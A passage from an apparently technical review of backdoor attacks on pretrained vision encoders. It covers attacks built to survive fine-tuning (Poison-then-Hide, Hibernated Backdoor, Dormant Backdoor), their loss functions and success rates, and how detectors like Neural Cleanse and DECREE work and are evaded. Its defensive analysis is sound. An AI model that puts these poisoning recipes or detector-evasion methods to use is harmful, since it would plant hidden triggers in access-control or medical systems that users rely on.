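The builder also has little accuracy to gain from a higher rank. Hergenröther and Orvieto tried ranks from 1 to 16, and the best and worst results for each teacher were never more than 1.5 points apart. In their VMamba example, rank 2 meant training 0.8% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues built an attack to survive full fine-tuning, and it survived one run with adapters, but they did not try the 2019 attack with adapters. Adapters are therefore a good choice for accuracy, but their effect on security is unknown.

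Adapters also save little graphics memory, the resource that full fine-tuning strains most. The VMamba run with adapters used 67.5 GB, only about 7% less than full fine-tuning, though Hergenröther and Orvieto caution that their adapter code for this model was probably not well optimised. In that case, the builder would have given up measured protection for a small memory saving.

**Full fine-tuning** has the best evidence. Besides the aerial-photograph and tumour tests with an older type of network, Jin and colleagues ran the latent backdoor on two widely used transformers: CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on unlabelled ones. The student's task was to recognise land use in aerial photographs from a different collection than the attacker's. After full fine-tuning, the trigger changed only 0.62% of predictions to the target with CLIP and 0.87% with DINOv2. On tumour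 images from a hospital not included in the student's training data, the rate with DINOv2 was 2.49%.

Jin and colleagues do not report how their rebuilt attack performed with frozen layers, which weakens their results. If the attack would have failed there too, its failure after full fine-tuning is only weak evidence that fine-tuning defeats it. The 2019 face experiment doesn't have this problem, because the same backdoor succeeded every time when the injection layer stayed frozen. Together, the two studies are good evidence that ordinary full fine-tuning defeats the original attack, but they do not cover attacks designed to survive it.

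### A decision by data and trust

The table below applies to exposed student models, meaning those where an outsider could predict a valuable class, get images of it and present a trigger to the model. The image counts are rough judgements based mainly on the face and texture experiments, and the right limits will vary with the task.

| Labelled images per class | Publisher trusted and file verified | Origin unknown or file unverified |
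|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 | Train the last layer, and try adapters if accuracy is too low | Find a teacher whose origin can be verified, since full fine-tuning may be too inaccurate |
| About 20 to 100 | Compare the last layer, adapters and full fine-tuning on held-back pictures | Replace the teacher if possible; otherwise use full fine-tuning if it is accurate enough |
| Hundreds or more | Use full fine-tuning or adapters, whichever does better within the budget | Use full fine-tuning, then test the student for backdoors |

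Adapters do not appear in the right-hand column because nobody has measured their effect on the original attack. Partial tuning is also missing, because it protects only a builder who has guessed $K_t$ correctly.

A verified teacher doesn't make the left-hand column completely safe, because Wang and colleagues' older attack doesn't require tampering with the teacher and works well on face-recognition students that train only the last layer. For a door lock or a payment system, this risk is a reason to prefer full fine-tuning even with a trusted teacher, provided the student remains accurate enough.

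Whichever method the builder chooses, they should check that training changed the lower layers. Some training recipes update these layers in much smaller steps than the upper ones, to preserve what the teacher has learned. A student can therefore be called fully fine-tuned even though its lower layers are nearly identical to the teacher's. To check, the builder can compare the features that the teacher and student produce for the same pictures, layer by layer. If the features have hardly changed, the builder should treat those layers as frozen, though even large differences don't prove that a backdoor is gone.

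The finance company probably has only a few selfies of each employee, so it falls in the top right-hand cell. It could try full fine-tuning, but with so little data the student might start rejecting the real finance director, and staff would soon press for the old version. Getting the original teacher from its publisher is still a better option. The ceramics factory can choose the number of layers by accuracy alone, as long as it stays unexposed.

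## Backdoors built to survive retraining of every layer

Full fine-tuning defeats the original latent backdoor because that attack relies on the user freezing the injection layer. An attacker who expects the user to retrain every layer can prepare the teacher differently, as Jin and colleagues did in 2026 with an attack they call Poison-then-Hide. In their main test, the trigger still succeeded 87.05% of the time after the user retrained every layer on clean images, so full fine-tuning is no longer enough to make an unverified teacher safe.

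### Earlier attempts

Retraining on clean pictures barely changes neurons that those pictures hardly activate, but a defender may prune (delete) such neurons. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses neurons that are active enough to escape pruning but not active enough for retraining to change them much. On a face model, it succeeded 95.4% of the time with neurons chosen this way and 48.2% with random ones. The paper presents this as a way to defeat retraining, but the attack assumes that the user freezes the first $K$ layers, so it doesn't show that a backdoor can survive full fine-tuning.

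Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hibernated Backdoor*, tried to make the user's own training teach the backdoor. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean pictures, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest. Let $g_m$ be the same for triggered pictures with the target's label. A training step of size $\eta$ on clean pictures moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_c$, which changes the loss on triggered pictures by about

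$$\Delta\ell_m \approx -\eta\; g_m\cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the change is negative, and each clean step also strengthens the backdoor. Ning and colleagues try to align the gradients by increasing their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They alternate this with ordinary training and with training that teaches the model to ignore the trigger. On handwritten digits, the trigger worked on 0.16% of pictures before fine-tuning and 98.22% afterwards.

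Another version of the backdoor is activated only by fine-tuning on particular data, in this case digits with a white border. The attack succeeded 4.97% of the time when 40% of the fine-tuning pictures had the border, and 99.84% of the time when all of them did. Someone who fine-tunes a trial copy on other pictures and then tests it could miss such a backdoor.

In Hibernated Backdoor, the attacker needs images distributed like the user's, and the user keeps the model's existing classes. A student model trained for a new task is harder to attack. When Jin and colleagues transferred an ImageNet teacher to aerial photographs, the attack succeeded only 12.30% of the time.

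Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, hid a backdoor more simply, by implanting an ordinary one and then training only some of the layers to cancel its effect. The other layers still respond to the trigger, so the user's training can undo the cancellation and restore the backdoor. Their student models also kept the teacher's classes.

Poison-then-Hide also simulates the user's training in advance, a technique that had already appeared in work on language models. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small models so that a simulated round of fine-tuning would bring out an unwanted behaviour, such as advertising a product. Fine-tuning itself is the trigger, so later inputs need no special pattern.

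### How Poison-then-Hide works

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes what looks like an ordinary ImageNet encoder. The attacker can't touch the user's data or training, but knows roughly what the task will be and has some pictures for it, including pictures of the target class. The attack then has three stages:

1. Choose a trigger that works on simulated students.
2. Teach the encoder the expected task and the backdoor together.
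3. Suppress the backdoor before publishing the encoder.

For the first stage, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the honest model on the expected task. These are the simulated students, $S_1,\dots,S_R$. The attacker then looks for a faint pattern $\delta$, covering the whole picture, that minimises

$$-\lambda_0\log\big(1-p_0(y_t\mid x+\delta)\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ell\big(S_r(x+\delta),\,y_t\big)$$

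averaged over the attacker's pictures. Here $p_0$ is the probability that the model gives to the target before fine-tuning, and $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ set the balance. The first term penalises a trigger that already works on the original model. The second rewards one that makes the simulated students choose the target. Jin and colleagues allowed the pattern to change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

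The latent backdoor's trigger only had to imitate the target at one layer of one network. This trigger has to work on several networks after training has changed all their layers, so it can't depend on any one network's exact weights.

In the second stage, the attacker trains the encoder's weights $\theta$, starting from the honest weights $\theta_0$, to lower

$$\lambda_c\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda_p\,\ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),y_t\big)+\lambda_d\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F_\theta(x)\,\|\,F_{\theta_0}(x)\big)+\lambda_s\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

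The first two terms, which are the same as in *BadNets*, train the model to give clean images their correct labels and triggered images the target's label. The third keeps the model's outputs close to those of the model without the backdoor, and the fourth does the same for its weights. Together they help the encoder continue to pass for an ImageNet model.

The third stage replaces the backdoor term with a penalty on the scores $z$ that the model gives a triggered picture:

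$$\max\Big(0,\;m+z_{y_t}-\max_{k\neq y_t}z_k\Big)$$

The penalty reaches zero once some other class outscores the target by at least the margin $m$. If $m$ were 1 and the target scored 5 while the best other class scored 3, the penalty would be 3. The attacker publishes the resulting encoder, and the user adds a new output layer and fine-tunes the whole model on clean pictures.

### What survived full fine-tuning

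The main experiments used teachers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The students learned to recognise house numbers (SVHN), 45 kinds of aerial scene (RESISC) or tumours (Camelyon17). The attacker's and the user's images came from the same dataset but did not overlap. Jin and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones, including a version of Gloaguen and colleagues' method adapted for images, and ran each attack five times.

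| Attack success rate after full fine-tuning | House numbers, ResNet-18 | Aerial, ResNet-50 | Aerial, CLIP | Tumours, ResNet-50 | Tumours, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 54.10% | 87.05% | 60.41% | 97.78% | 73.30% |
| Adapted language-model method | 52.33% | 22.40% | 2.01% | 97.42% | 59.88% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 53.81% | 12.30% | 2.10% | 97.33% | 53.10% |
| Latent backdoor (2019) | Not reported | 2.26% | 1.88% | 50.66% | 49.39% |
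| Expected by chance | 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 50% | 50% |

Poison-then-Hide came first in every column, but it was clearly ahead only on the aerial photographs. The other two fine-tuning attacks did about as well on house numbers, and on tumours with ResNet-50. So attackers could already make backdoors that survive full fine-tuning in some settings, and the new method extends this to harder ones.

The user would have seen nothing wrong in ordinary tests. The backdoored aerial student had a clean accuracy of 92.87%, and students with the other attacks scored between 92.46% and 93.08%.

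Jin and colleagues also tried a change of data. In one case, the attacker prepared with RESISC and the user trained on UC Merced, a different collection of aerial photographs. In the other, the user trained on tumour images from three hospitals and tested the student on a fourth. These are the flip rates, which leave out pictures that the student would have assigned to the target anyway:

| Student | Poison-then-Hide | Best earlier targeted attack | Latent backdoor |
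|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, ResNet-50 | 87.46% | 17.93% | 0.14% |
| UC Merced, CLIP | 48.91% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| UC Merced, DINOv2 | 39.74% | 5.29% | 0.87% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 71.81% | 63.26% | 1.89% |
| Camelyon17, DINOv2 | 40.47% | 23.15% | 2.49% |

Some of these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for CLIP on UC Merced runs from about 32% to 66%, and the intervals for the two best attacks overlap widely on Camelyon17 with ResNet-50. But even the lowest flip rate in the first column is far too high for a system that controls access or screens patients.

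A user can't count on more data to remove the backdoor. In the house-number task, an attacker with 3,000 pictures still succeeded 55.29% of the time against a user with about 200 times as many. Choosing unusual training settings may not help either. In one run, the attack succeeded 58.09% of the time even though the simulated students had trained differently from the user, for example by training only the output layer while the user fine-tuned every layer. Success fell to 38.26% when the simulated students were poorly trained, having seen only a tenth of the data.

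Adapters gave no protection in the only run so far that tested them against this attack, which covered one network, one task and one adapter setting. A ResNet-18 student trained only 2.54% of its weights on house numbers, and the attack succeeded 54.98% of the time, almost the same rate as after full fine-tuning.

### Does the attack need a tampered encoder?

Like the 2019 experiments, those by Jin and colleagues don't test the trigger on students of an honest teacher. This control matters even more here because, in the first stage, the attacker designs the trigger to fool simulated students of the honest model. If the trigger also works on new students of that model, an attacker could get some of the reported success without changing any weights.

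The trigger's design penalises any effect on the original model and rewards an effect on fine-tuned copies. One would therefore expect low success before fine-tuning and high success after it, with or without the other two stages, so the trigger would seem inactive until fine-tuning in either case.

The comparison of triggers fits this suspicion. Of the patterns that Jin and colleagues tried in poisoned encoders, only the one designed using simulated students remained effective after full fine-tuning. So the choice of trigger matters a great deal, but it is less clear whether the poisoning matters as much.

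Jin and colleagues saved the encoder at different points during the second stage, when the backdoor was already strong but the encoder had learned the expected task to different degrees. Encoders that had learned the task better led to higher attack success after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. This is some evidence that the encoder's weights make a difference. But encoders saved later had also trained for longer with the trigger and may have been more like the simulated students, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the task better caused the higher success.

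Testing the finished trigger on a few fine-tuned copies of the untampered encoder would show how much the tampering adds. Until someone reports that test, 87.05% is an upper limit on that amount.

### The retest of the 2019 attack

The latent backdoor probably fails against full fine-tuning, but the contrast between 87.05% and 2.26% in this experiment is weak evidence for that, because the rebuilt attack may never have worked.

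Before fine-tuning, the aerial model with the latent backdoor had an attack success rate of 1.27%. A latent backdoor isn't meant to show in the teacher's outputs, so either a successful implant or a failed one could produce this low rate.

The figure is hard to use because the model's clean accuracy at that point was only 0.31% on aerial photographs, when guessing among 45 classes would get 2.2%. Its output layer had evidently not learned the task. Jin and colleagues don't specify which output layer they used for this measurement, whose implementation of the 2019 attack they used, or how large the trigger was in the baseline attack. If they limited the trigger to faint changes, as in their comparison of trigger patterns, the attacker had a much harder job than in 2019.

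The same problem affects the low success of Poison-then-Hide before fine-tuning. The attack succeeded on only 0.01% of triggered aerial photographs, but the hidden encoder's accuracy on clean ones was 2.09%, no better than chance. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since a model that can't recognise parking lots in clean photographs is unlikely to label triggered ones as parking lots, whether or not the backdoor is hidden.

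For CLIP, there is a stronger hint that the latent backdoor was never implanted. The encoder with the rebuilt attack had an ImageNet accuracy of 85.93% for both targets, a parking lot and "no tumour", with no variation to two decimal places across five runs for each. Ten separate attacks that changed the weights would be unlikely to all produce the same accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the attack left the CLIP encoder unchanged, in which case its failure after fine-tuning is not evidence of whether a latent backdoor would survive. With ResNet-50, the accuracies differed between the targets (74.05% and 63.76%), so the attack changed that network, though perhaps not in the way it should have.

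Jin and colleagues do not report two measurements that would distinguish a backdoor that was never implanted from one that the user's training removed. The first is the distance between triggered pictures and the target at the injection layer before that training. The second is the attack's success rate on a student that keeps that layer frozen.

Ning and colleagues had already run a more useful comparison in 2022. Their version of the latent backdoor succeeded 93.16% of the time with a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. With the same type of network and data, its success rate fell sharply as the user retrained more layers, while Hibernated Backdoor's held steady or improved. They were also testing a rival to their own attack, but a drop from a high success rate is much better evidence than the failure of an attack that may never have worked. Together with the original face experiment, this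 result supports the view that full fine-tuning defeats the 2019 method.

### Why the trigger works again after training

Jin and colleagues offer some theory, but state that it does not explain how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. Their most relevant result gives a condition under which a trigger that works on a simulated student also works on the real one. Let $\kappa$ be the margin by which the target wins on the simulated student. The real student is certain to choose the target too if

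$$\kappa>\sqrt2\,C\left[(1+\eta L)^T d_0+\frac{\rho}{L}\Big((1+\eta L)^T-1\Big)\right]$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance between the two models' weights before training, and $\rho$ is the largest difference between their gradients. Training takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$. As the weights move, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $C$ limits how fast the scores can change.

The condition is reasonable because the trigger is more likely to carry over if the simulation resembles the real training and the margin is large. But the right-hand side grows very quickly. With $\eta L=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, $(1+\eta L)^T$ is about 21,000, so even a tiny initial difference would require a very large margin. The attack can work without meeting the condition, and probably does in practice, so the evidence that the backdoor survives comes from the experiments rather than the theory.

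A more concrete explanation, suggested by the stages of the attack, is that an encoder already trained on the expected task needs less correction, so the user's training may change its weights less and do less damage to the backdoor. The ImageNet accuracies after fine-tuning on aerial photographs fit this fairly well. The Poison-then-Hide encoder kept 28.96%, against 13.11% for the one with the latent backdoor, which had not been trained on aerial photographs beforehand. But the Hibernated Backdoor encoder kept 25.78% and that attack mostly failed, so learning the task in advance may help but not be enough.

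CLIP's ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 85.64% to 85.20%, while ResNet-50's fell from 75.58% to 28.96%. This casts doubt on Jin and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP is harder to attack than ResNet-50 because its features shift more during fine-tuning.

The suppression in the third stage may be shallow. It acts on the scores of an output layer that the user then discards, so some of it may disappear before the user's training begins. Shin and Park deliberately used this kind of fragility when they concealed a backdoor in the last few layers of some networks. In Jin and colleagues' house-number task, leaving out the suppression term changed the final success rate only from 59.21% to 52.35%. Suppression therefore seems to do little to help the backdoor survive, and "reactivation" may overstate what happens, since the trigger may never have stopped working on the lower layers.

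### Where the attack stops working

Even an attacker who has predicted the task and the target class needs pictures reasonably similar to the user's. In the test with the digit 2, the flip rate fell from 45.22% to 0.04% when the user trained on handwritten digits instead of house numbers. The student model trained on handwriting assigned 10.32% of clean pictures and 10.37% of triggered ones to the digit 2, so the trigger had essentially no effect. The smaller change of data in the UC Merced test gave no such protection.

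Lower image quality also weakens the trigger, but it reduces clean accuracy too. Adding moderate random noise to the UC Merced images cut attack success from 93.88% to 36.27% and clean accuracy from 89.50% to 74.13%. With weaker noise, attack success was 78.24% and clean accuracy was 84.16%.

The backdoor can also disappear if the user happens to train on the pictures that the attacker poisoned, this time with their correct labels:

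| Share of the poisoned pictures in the user's data | Flip rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.64% | 85.86% |
| 25% | 45.77% | 85.23% |
| 50% | 49.38% | 85.60% |
| 75% | 6.40% | 86.37% |
| 100% | 0.00% | 83.64% |

The results in the second and third rows varied so much between runs that the averages mean little. The last row is striking because it involves only 919 pictures. Jin and colleagues describe them as clean versions, which suggests they did not carry the trigger. If so, the result is good evidence that the tampered weights matter, since a few hundred ordinary pictures should not stop a trigger that works on any student. If the pictures did carry the trigger, the user was simply teaching the student to ignore it.

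The house-number experiment makes the result harder to interpret, because the flip rate was still 45.22% even though the user's data also included the collection the attacker had drawn from. The poisoned pictures may have been too small a part of that much larger collection to have the same effect. A user can't plan this defence, because only the attacker knows which pictures to include. The user could still include them by chance if both sides use the same public collection.

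Attackers may now have less need to foresee the user's task. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that they say requires no knowledge of it. The attack also simulates the user's fine-tuning, but adjusts the trigger and the encoder together. In tests, the attacker prepared a CLIP model using only ImageNet, and the user then fine-tuned it on one of five other datasets, including food, flowers and pets. On each dataset, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time after.

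These users trained adapters on 16 pictures per class. Li and colleagues report full fine-tuning in only one setting, where the attack succeeded 96.50% of the time. The other figures in that comparison match those from an easier experiment, in which the attacker's pictures came from the same collection as the user's but showed different classes. Training on so few pictures may also have changed the user's encoder only slightly.

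The claim about the target is harder to accept as it stands. Li and colleagues' method needs a target class while the attacker is preparing the encoder, and they used the first class of each collection. They argue that a concept such as "dog" has similar features in different collections, which would let an attacker target it without knowing the rest of the task, but the attacker would still have to choose the concept. Li and colleagues don't explain how an attacker who prepares the encoder on ImageNet alone could target a class that ImageNet may not contain, and they don't test the trigger on students of a clean encoder. Jin and colleagues did not include this attack in their comparison.

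These limits offer the finance company little reassurance, because its task and target are easy to guess. If the company keeps the unverified teacher, full fine-tuning protects it from the 2019 attack but perhaps not from a newer one. The closed cabinet still protects the ceramics factory, but the factory should rely less on the obscurity of its six firing defects.

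## What tests of the teacher alone can show

A company could test a downloaded teacher before building on it, and a site that hosts models could test every upload. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a latent backdoor "cannot be detected by any testing on the teacher model", though in their conclusion they wrote only that detection is "nearly impossible". Their argument covers only tests that use the teacher's output labels, and the attack may still leave a trace in its features.

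### Accuracy and the list of classes

Checking the list of output classes is easy but reveals almost nothing, because the attacker has put the original output layer back and the list matches the documentation. Many encoders come without an output layer and so have no list to check.

Clean accuracy is more informative, but mainly when it is low. If a teacher scores far below its published accuracy, someone may have tampered with it, but a damaged file or badly prepared test images could have the same effect.

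In 2026 experiments by Jin and colleagues, a ResNet-50 encoder with their concealed backdoor scored 75.58% on ImageNet. The same starting model scored 78.27% after a rival attack, so the unmodified model presumably scored at least about that. A buyer who knew its published score could have noticed a drop of at least about 2.7 points. With CLIP, the encoder with the concealed backdoor scored 85.64%, against 85.93% for one that the attacker had apparently failed to change. Few buyers would be suspicious of a 0.29-point gap.

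### Neural Cleanse

A more demanding test looks for the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a model call every image a stop sign normally takes a large change to each image, but a small one is enough if the model has a trigger for "stop sign". Their method has three steps:

1. Take one of the model's labels and find the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to nearly every image.
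2. Do the same for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patterns and flag any label whose pattern is unusually small.

For a label $y$, the first step solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(F(A(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $A(x)$ adds a pattern to an image as the latent backdoor does, with a mask $m$ and colours $\Delta$, but this time the search has to find the mask as well as the colours. The mask's values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the pattern can be partly transparent. The size $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of these values, so a solid patch of 100 pixels has size 100. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

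For the third step, write $s_y$ for the size of the pattern found for label $y$ and $\tilde s$ for the median size. Each label gets an anomaly index:

$$\frac{|s_y-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-\tilde s|}$$

The method flags a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a model has seven labels with pattern sizes 16, 60, 80, 95, 100, 110 and 130. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 15. The label with size 16 has an index of $79/22.2\approx3.6$, so the method flags it. The label with size 60 has an index of about 1.6 and passes.

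Wang and colleagues tested six models with ordinary backdoors. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. The method wrongly flagged 23 labels in a face model with 1,283 labels. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising labels early. A full scan of a face model with 2,622 labels, the number in VGG-Face, could take up to 17 days.

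The pattern the search finds may differ a lot from the attacker's trigger. In one face model, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern of size 311 that worked as well.

### When the target has no label

Neural Cleanse tests the labels in the output layer one by one. The celebrity teacher has 2,622 labels, but none is for the employee, so the method never looks for a pattern that makes the model classify other people as the employee. For this reason, Yao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it "cannot be applied" to a teacher. Yao later ran it on the tampered teacher, and it found no trigger. Yao had helped to develop Neural Cleanse, so probably used it correctly. But Yao's dissertation reports only this outcome, without the pattern sizes, the anomaly index or the number of teachers tested.

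The missing label doesn't fully explain the failure. Triggered photographs have such similar features that the teacher would probably give most of them the same celebrity's name. The attacker doesn't care which celebrity that is, but Neural Cleanse tests that celebrity's label. The attacker's own patch would be one solution to its search, with a size of about 2,000 pixels (4% of a 224-by-224 picture).

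The test may still have found nothing for several reasons. The employee's features might lie between those of several celebrities, so that small differences decide the name and no celebrity gets 99% of the photographs. Other celebrities might need patterns no larger than this one, so it would not be an outlier. The search might also have missed the patch. The pattern sizes would help distinguish these explanations. For now, Yao's result is good evidence that a teacher with a latent backdoor can pass Neural Cleanse, but weak evidence that such teachers always pass.

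### Searching the features instead

An auditor can look for the attack's effect without knowing who the target is, by searching for a small pattern that makes the teacher produce similar features for unrelated images.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, built a detector called DECREE that does this. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) credits it as the first method for deciding whether an encoder contains a backdoor. It compares two lists of features by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Write $E(x)$ for the features that the encoder outputs. For $n$ clean images, DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that makes them nearly identical:

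$$\min_{m,\Delta}\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\cos\Big(E\big(A(x_p)\big),\,E\big(A(x_q)\big)\Big)>0.99$$

DECREE then divides the pattern's size by the largest possible size of an input, which gives roughly the share of the image that the pattern replaces. It flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

The effect of a trigger on the features can be very large. Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity of 1,024 random pictures in two encoders:

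| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Encoder with a backdoor | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 with a backdoor and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. It also worked when they used other pictures in place of the encoder's original training data. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. However, all the encoders were ResNets, and for attacks whose target was a picture, they included only backdoors that succeeded at least 99% of the time. Weaker backdoors might be harder to find.

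These error rates are low enough for a company checking one suspicious teacher but not for a host that scans every upload. Suppose one in 1,000 uploaded encoders has a backdoor and the host scans 100,000. At the rates above, DECREE would find about 99 of the 100 bad encoders but also flag about 1,800 good ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. The host would need a second test before removing anything.

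*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes another detector, SSL-Cleanse, which also needs no labels, no knowledge of the user's task and none of the original training data. BackdoorIDS instead checks each image when somebody submits it to a working system. Such a filter may protect a student, but a buyer can't use it to check in advance whether a teacher is safe.

### Would DECREE find the 2019 backdoor?

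Feng and colleagues did not try DECREE on the 2019 latent backdoor. Jin and colleagues rebuilt that attack and used DECREE, but report detection results only for their own attack.

DECREE should work here. The 2019 trigger covers 4% of the image, so if it brings triggered photographs close enough together, it is a valid solution with a score of about 0.04, well below the threshold of 0.1. DECREE could even find a smaller pattern with the same effect, as Neural Cleanse sometimes does.

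But Yao and colleagues don't report how similar the triggered photographs' features were, and a trigger can work every time without reaching an average similarity of 0.99. The auditor also has to choose which layer to scan. DECREE scans an encoder's final output, while the latent backdoor matches features at an injection layer that the auditor doesn't know. A close match at that layer should carry through to later layers, but those layers can magnify small differences, so it would be sensible to scan several layers.

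The thresholds also need checking, because Feng and colleagues chose them for encoders trained mostly without class labels, whereas VGG-Face was trained on labelled faces. Many networks also set negative features to zero, which raises the cosine similarity between unrelated images. An auditor should therefore run the same scan on clean teachers with the same architecture to see what scores are normal.

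That comparison would also supply part of the control missing from the 2019 experiments. If a small patch gives different photographs similar features even in a clean teacher, it will be hard to tell clean teachers from tampered ones with a feature test. If a clean teacher requires a much larger pattern than a tampered one, the test can distinguish them, and the altered weights contribute to the patch's effect.

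### Backdoors that pass both tests

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to avoid it. Feng and colleagues tried this by penalising the attack whenever triggered images became too similar. The encoder's score rose to 0.14, enough to pass, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They present this as a sign of robustness, since avoiding detection made the attack less effective. However, an undetected attack that works 70% of the time is still a serious failure for a door lock. The experiment covered only one encoder and one penalty strength, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

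Other attacks have evaded DECREE with smaller drawbacks. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) introduced BadVision, an attack on the encoders that allow chatbots to process images. DECREE detected an older attack in both encoders tested, but gave the BadVision versions scores of 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders.

Jin and colleagues then tested Neural Cleanse and DECREE against Poison-then-Hide, their attack designed to survive retraining of every layer. Neither method flagged any of the five concealed encoders or the ten clean ones.

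With a sample of only five, a detector that catches 45% of such encoders would still miss all of them about one time in 20. All five came from the same set-up, with a ResNet-50 and "parking lot" as the target, so the result is weak evidence about other networks or targets. It does show that an encoder can pass both tests and later produce a student with a working backdoor.

Part of the reason may be that the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, while DECREE looks for a small one. Feng and colleagues had warned that DECREE may miss such triggers. But its search can still include faint patterns, because the mask can be partly transparent. A mask with the value 0.063 at every pixel could change a mid-grey pixel by 8 levels out of 255, the most that Jin and colleagues allowed, and would score only 0.063.

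Another explanation is that the triggered images do not share one set of features. Poison-then-Hide trains the encoder through labels, so the images only have to fall on the target class's side of a decision boundary. Their features may therefore not be similar enough for DECREE to detect the backdoor. Adding the true trigger to images and measuring how similar their features are would show whether this is the case.

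Jin and colleagues also adapted CLIP-Inspector, a detector made for CLIP, and it flagged all five CLIP models they tested. These models were probably finished students, because after repair they classified 95.07% of aerial photographs correctly, while the concealed CLIP encoder classified only 2.27% correctly. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone can find this backdoor in the teacher.

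### Training trial students

An auditor who can guess the target class can also collect pictures of classes that future users might add, train a trial student on them and scan that student. If the guess is right, the student has a label for the target, which a method such as Neural Cleanse can test.

Feng and colleagues show both the promise and the weakness of this approach. They took an encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit 1 in a dataset of house numbers and trained three students from it. They then scanned the students with Neural Cleanse and ABS, another scanner for labelled models.

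| Student task | Includes the target | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| German traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged only the student with the target class, and Neural Cleanse barely flagged it. Yao likewise found that Neural Cleanse did not detect the latent backdoor when a student of the tampered teacher lacked the target class.

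A company is much better placed than a model host to run this audit, because it knows which classes it will add. It can also test many of them at once, since a single trial student can include all its employees. A host can try politicians and other public figures, but has no reason to include the finance director of a particular company. The trial pictures should also look like those the real student will learn from, because a backdoor that works with house numbers may do nothing in a student trained on handwriting.

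How the trial student is trained also affects whether a backdoor appears. The 2019 backdoor is most likely to appear when only the last layer is trained, whereas a backdoor designed for full fine-tuning may appear only in a fully fine-tuned student. A clean result is also only as reliable as the scanner, and Neural Cleanse detects latent backdoors poorly even after they have become active in a student.

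An auditor with pictures of a likely target could skip the student and search the teacher's features directly. Let $\phi_c$ be the average features of class $c$ at layer $k$. The auditor would look for the smallest pattern that moves other images there:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x D\big(T_k(A(x)),\,\phi_c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

This is nearly the calculation the attacker uses to make the trigger, with a penalty on the pattern's size. It would be a strong warning if a class needed a far smaller pattern in the suspect teacher than in a clean one. The auditor would first have to try the method on teachers with known latent backdoors, and the method would still depend on guessing which class the attacker targeted.

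### Backdoors that wait for distillation

Tests of the teacher have a similar limitation in knowledge distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's outputs. An attack called SCAR creates a backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher but becomes active in a student distilled from it, so a test that checks only for a working trigger in the teacher could miss it.

*BackWeak* (2025) criticises SCAR and a similar attack because their triggers often rely on noticeably adversarial changes to the image, which can mislead a model even if nobody has tampered with it. The same doubt applies to the latent backdoor. *BackWeak* includes the missing control by also testing its triggers on honest teachers, where they generally increased predictions of the target by less than 10%. In a tampered teacher, they succeeded almost every time. That backdoor is already active in the teacher, so there is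 something for a scanner to detect.

The same is true of some other attacks that survive distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models don't reliably pass to a distilled student. It then introduced a backdoor that does pass, with a trigger built from pieces of text common in the training data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) applies a related idea to images, using patterns that already occur in the user's clean pictures.

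Even a perfect test of the teacher would not protect every distilled student. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack that starts from a clean teacher and tampers only with the distillation data.

### Limits in theory

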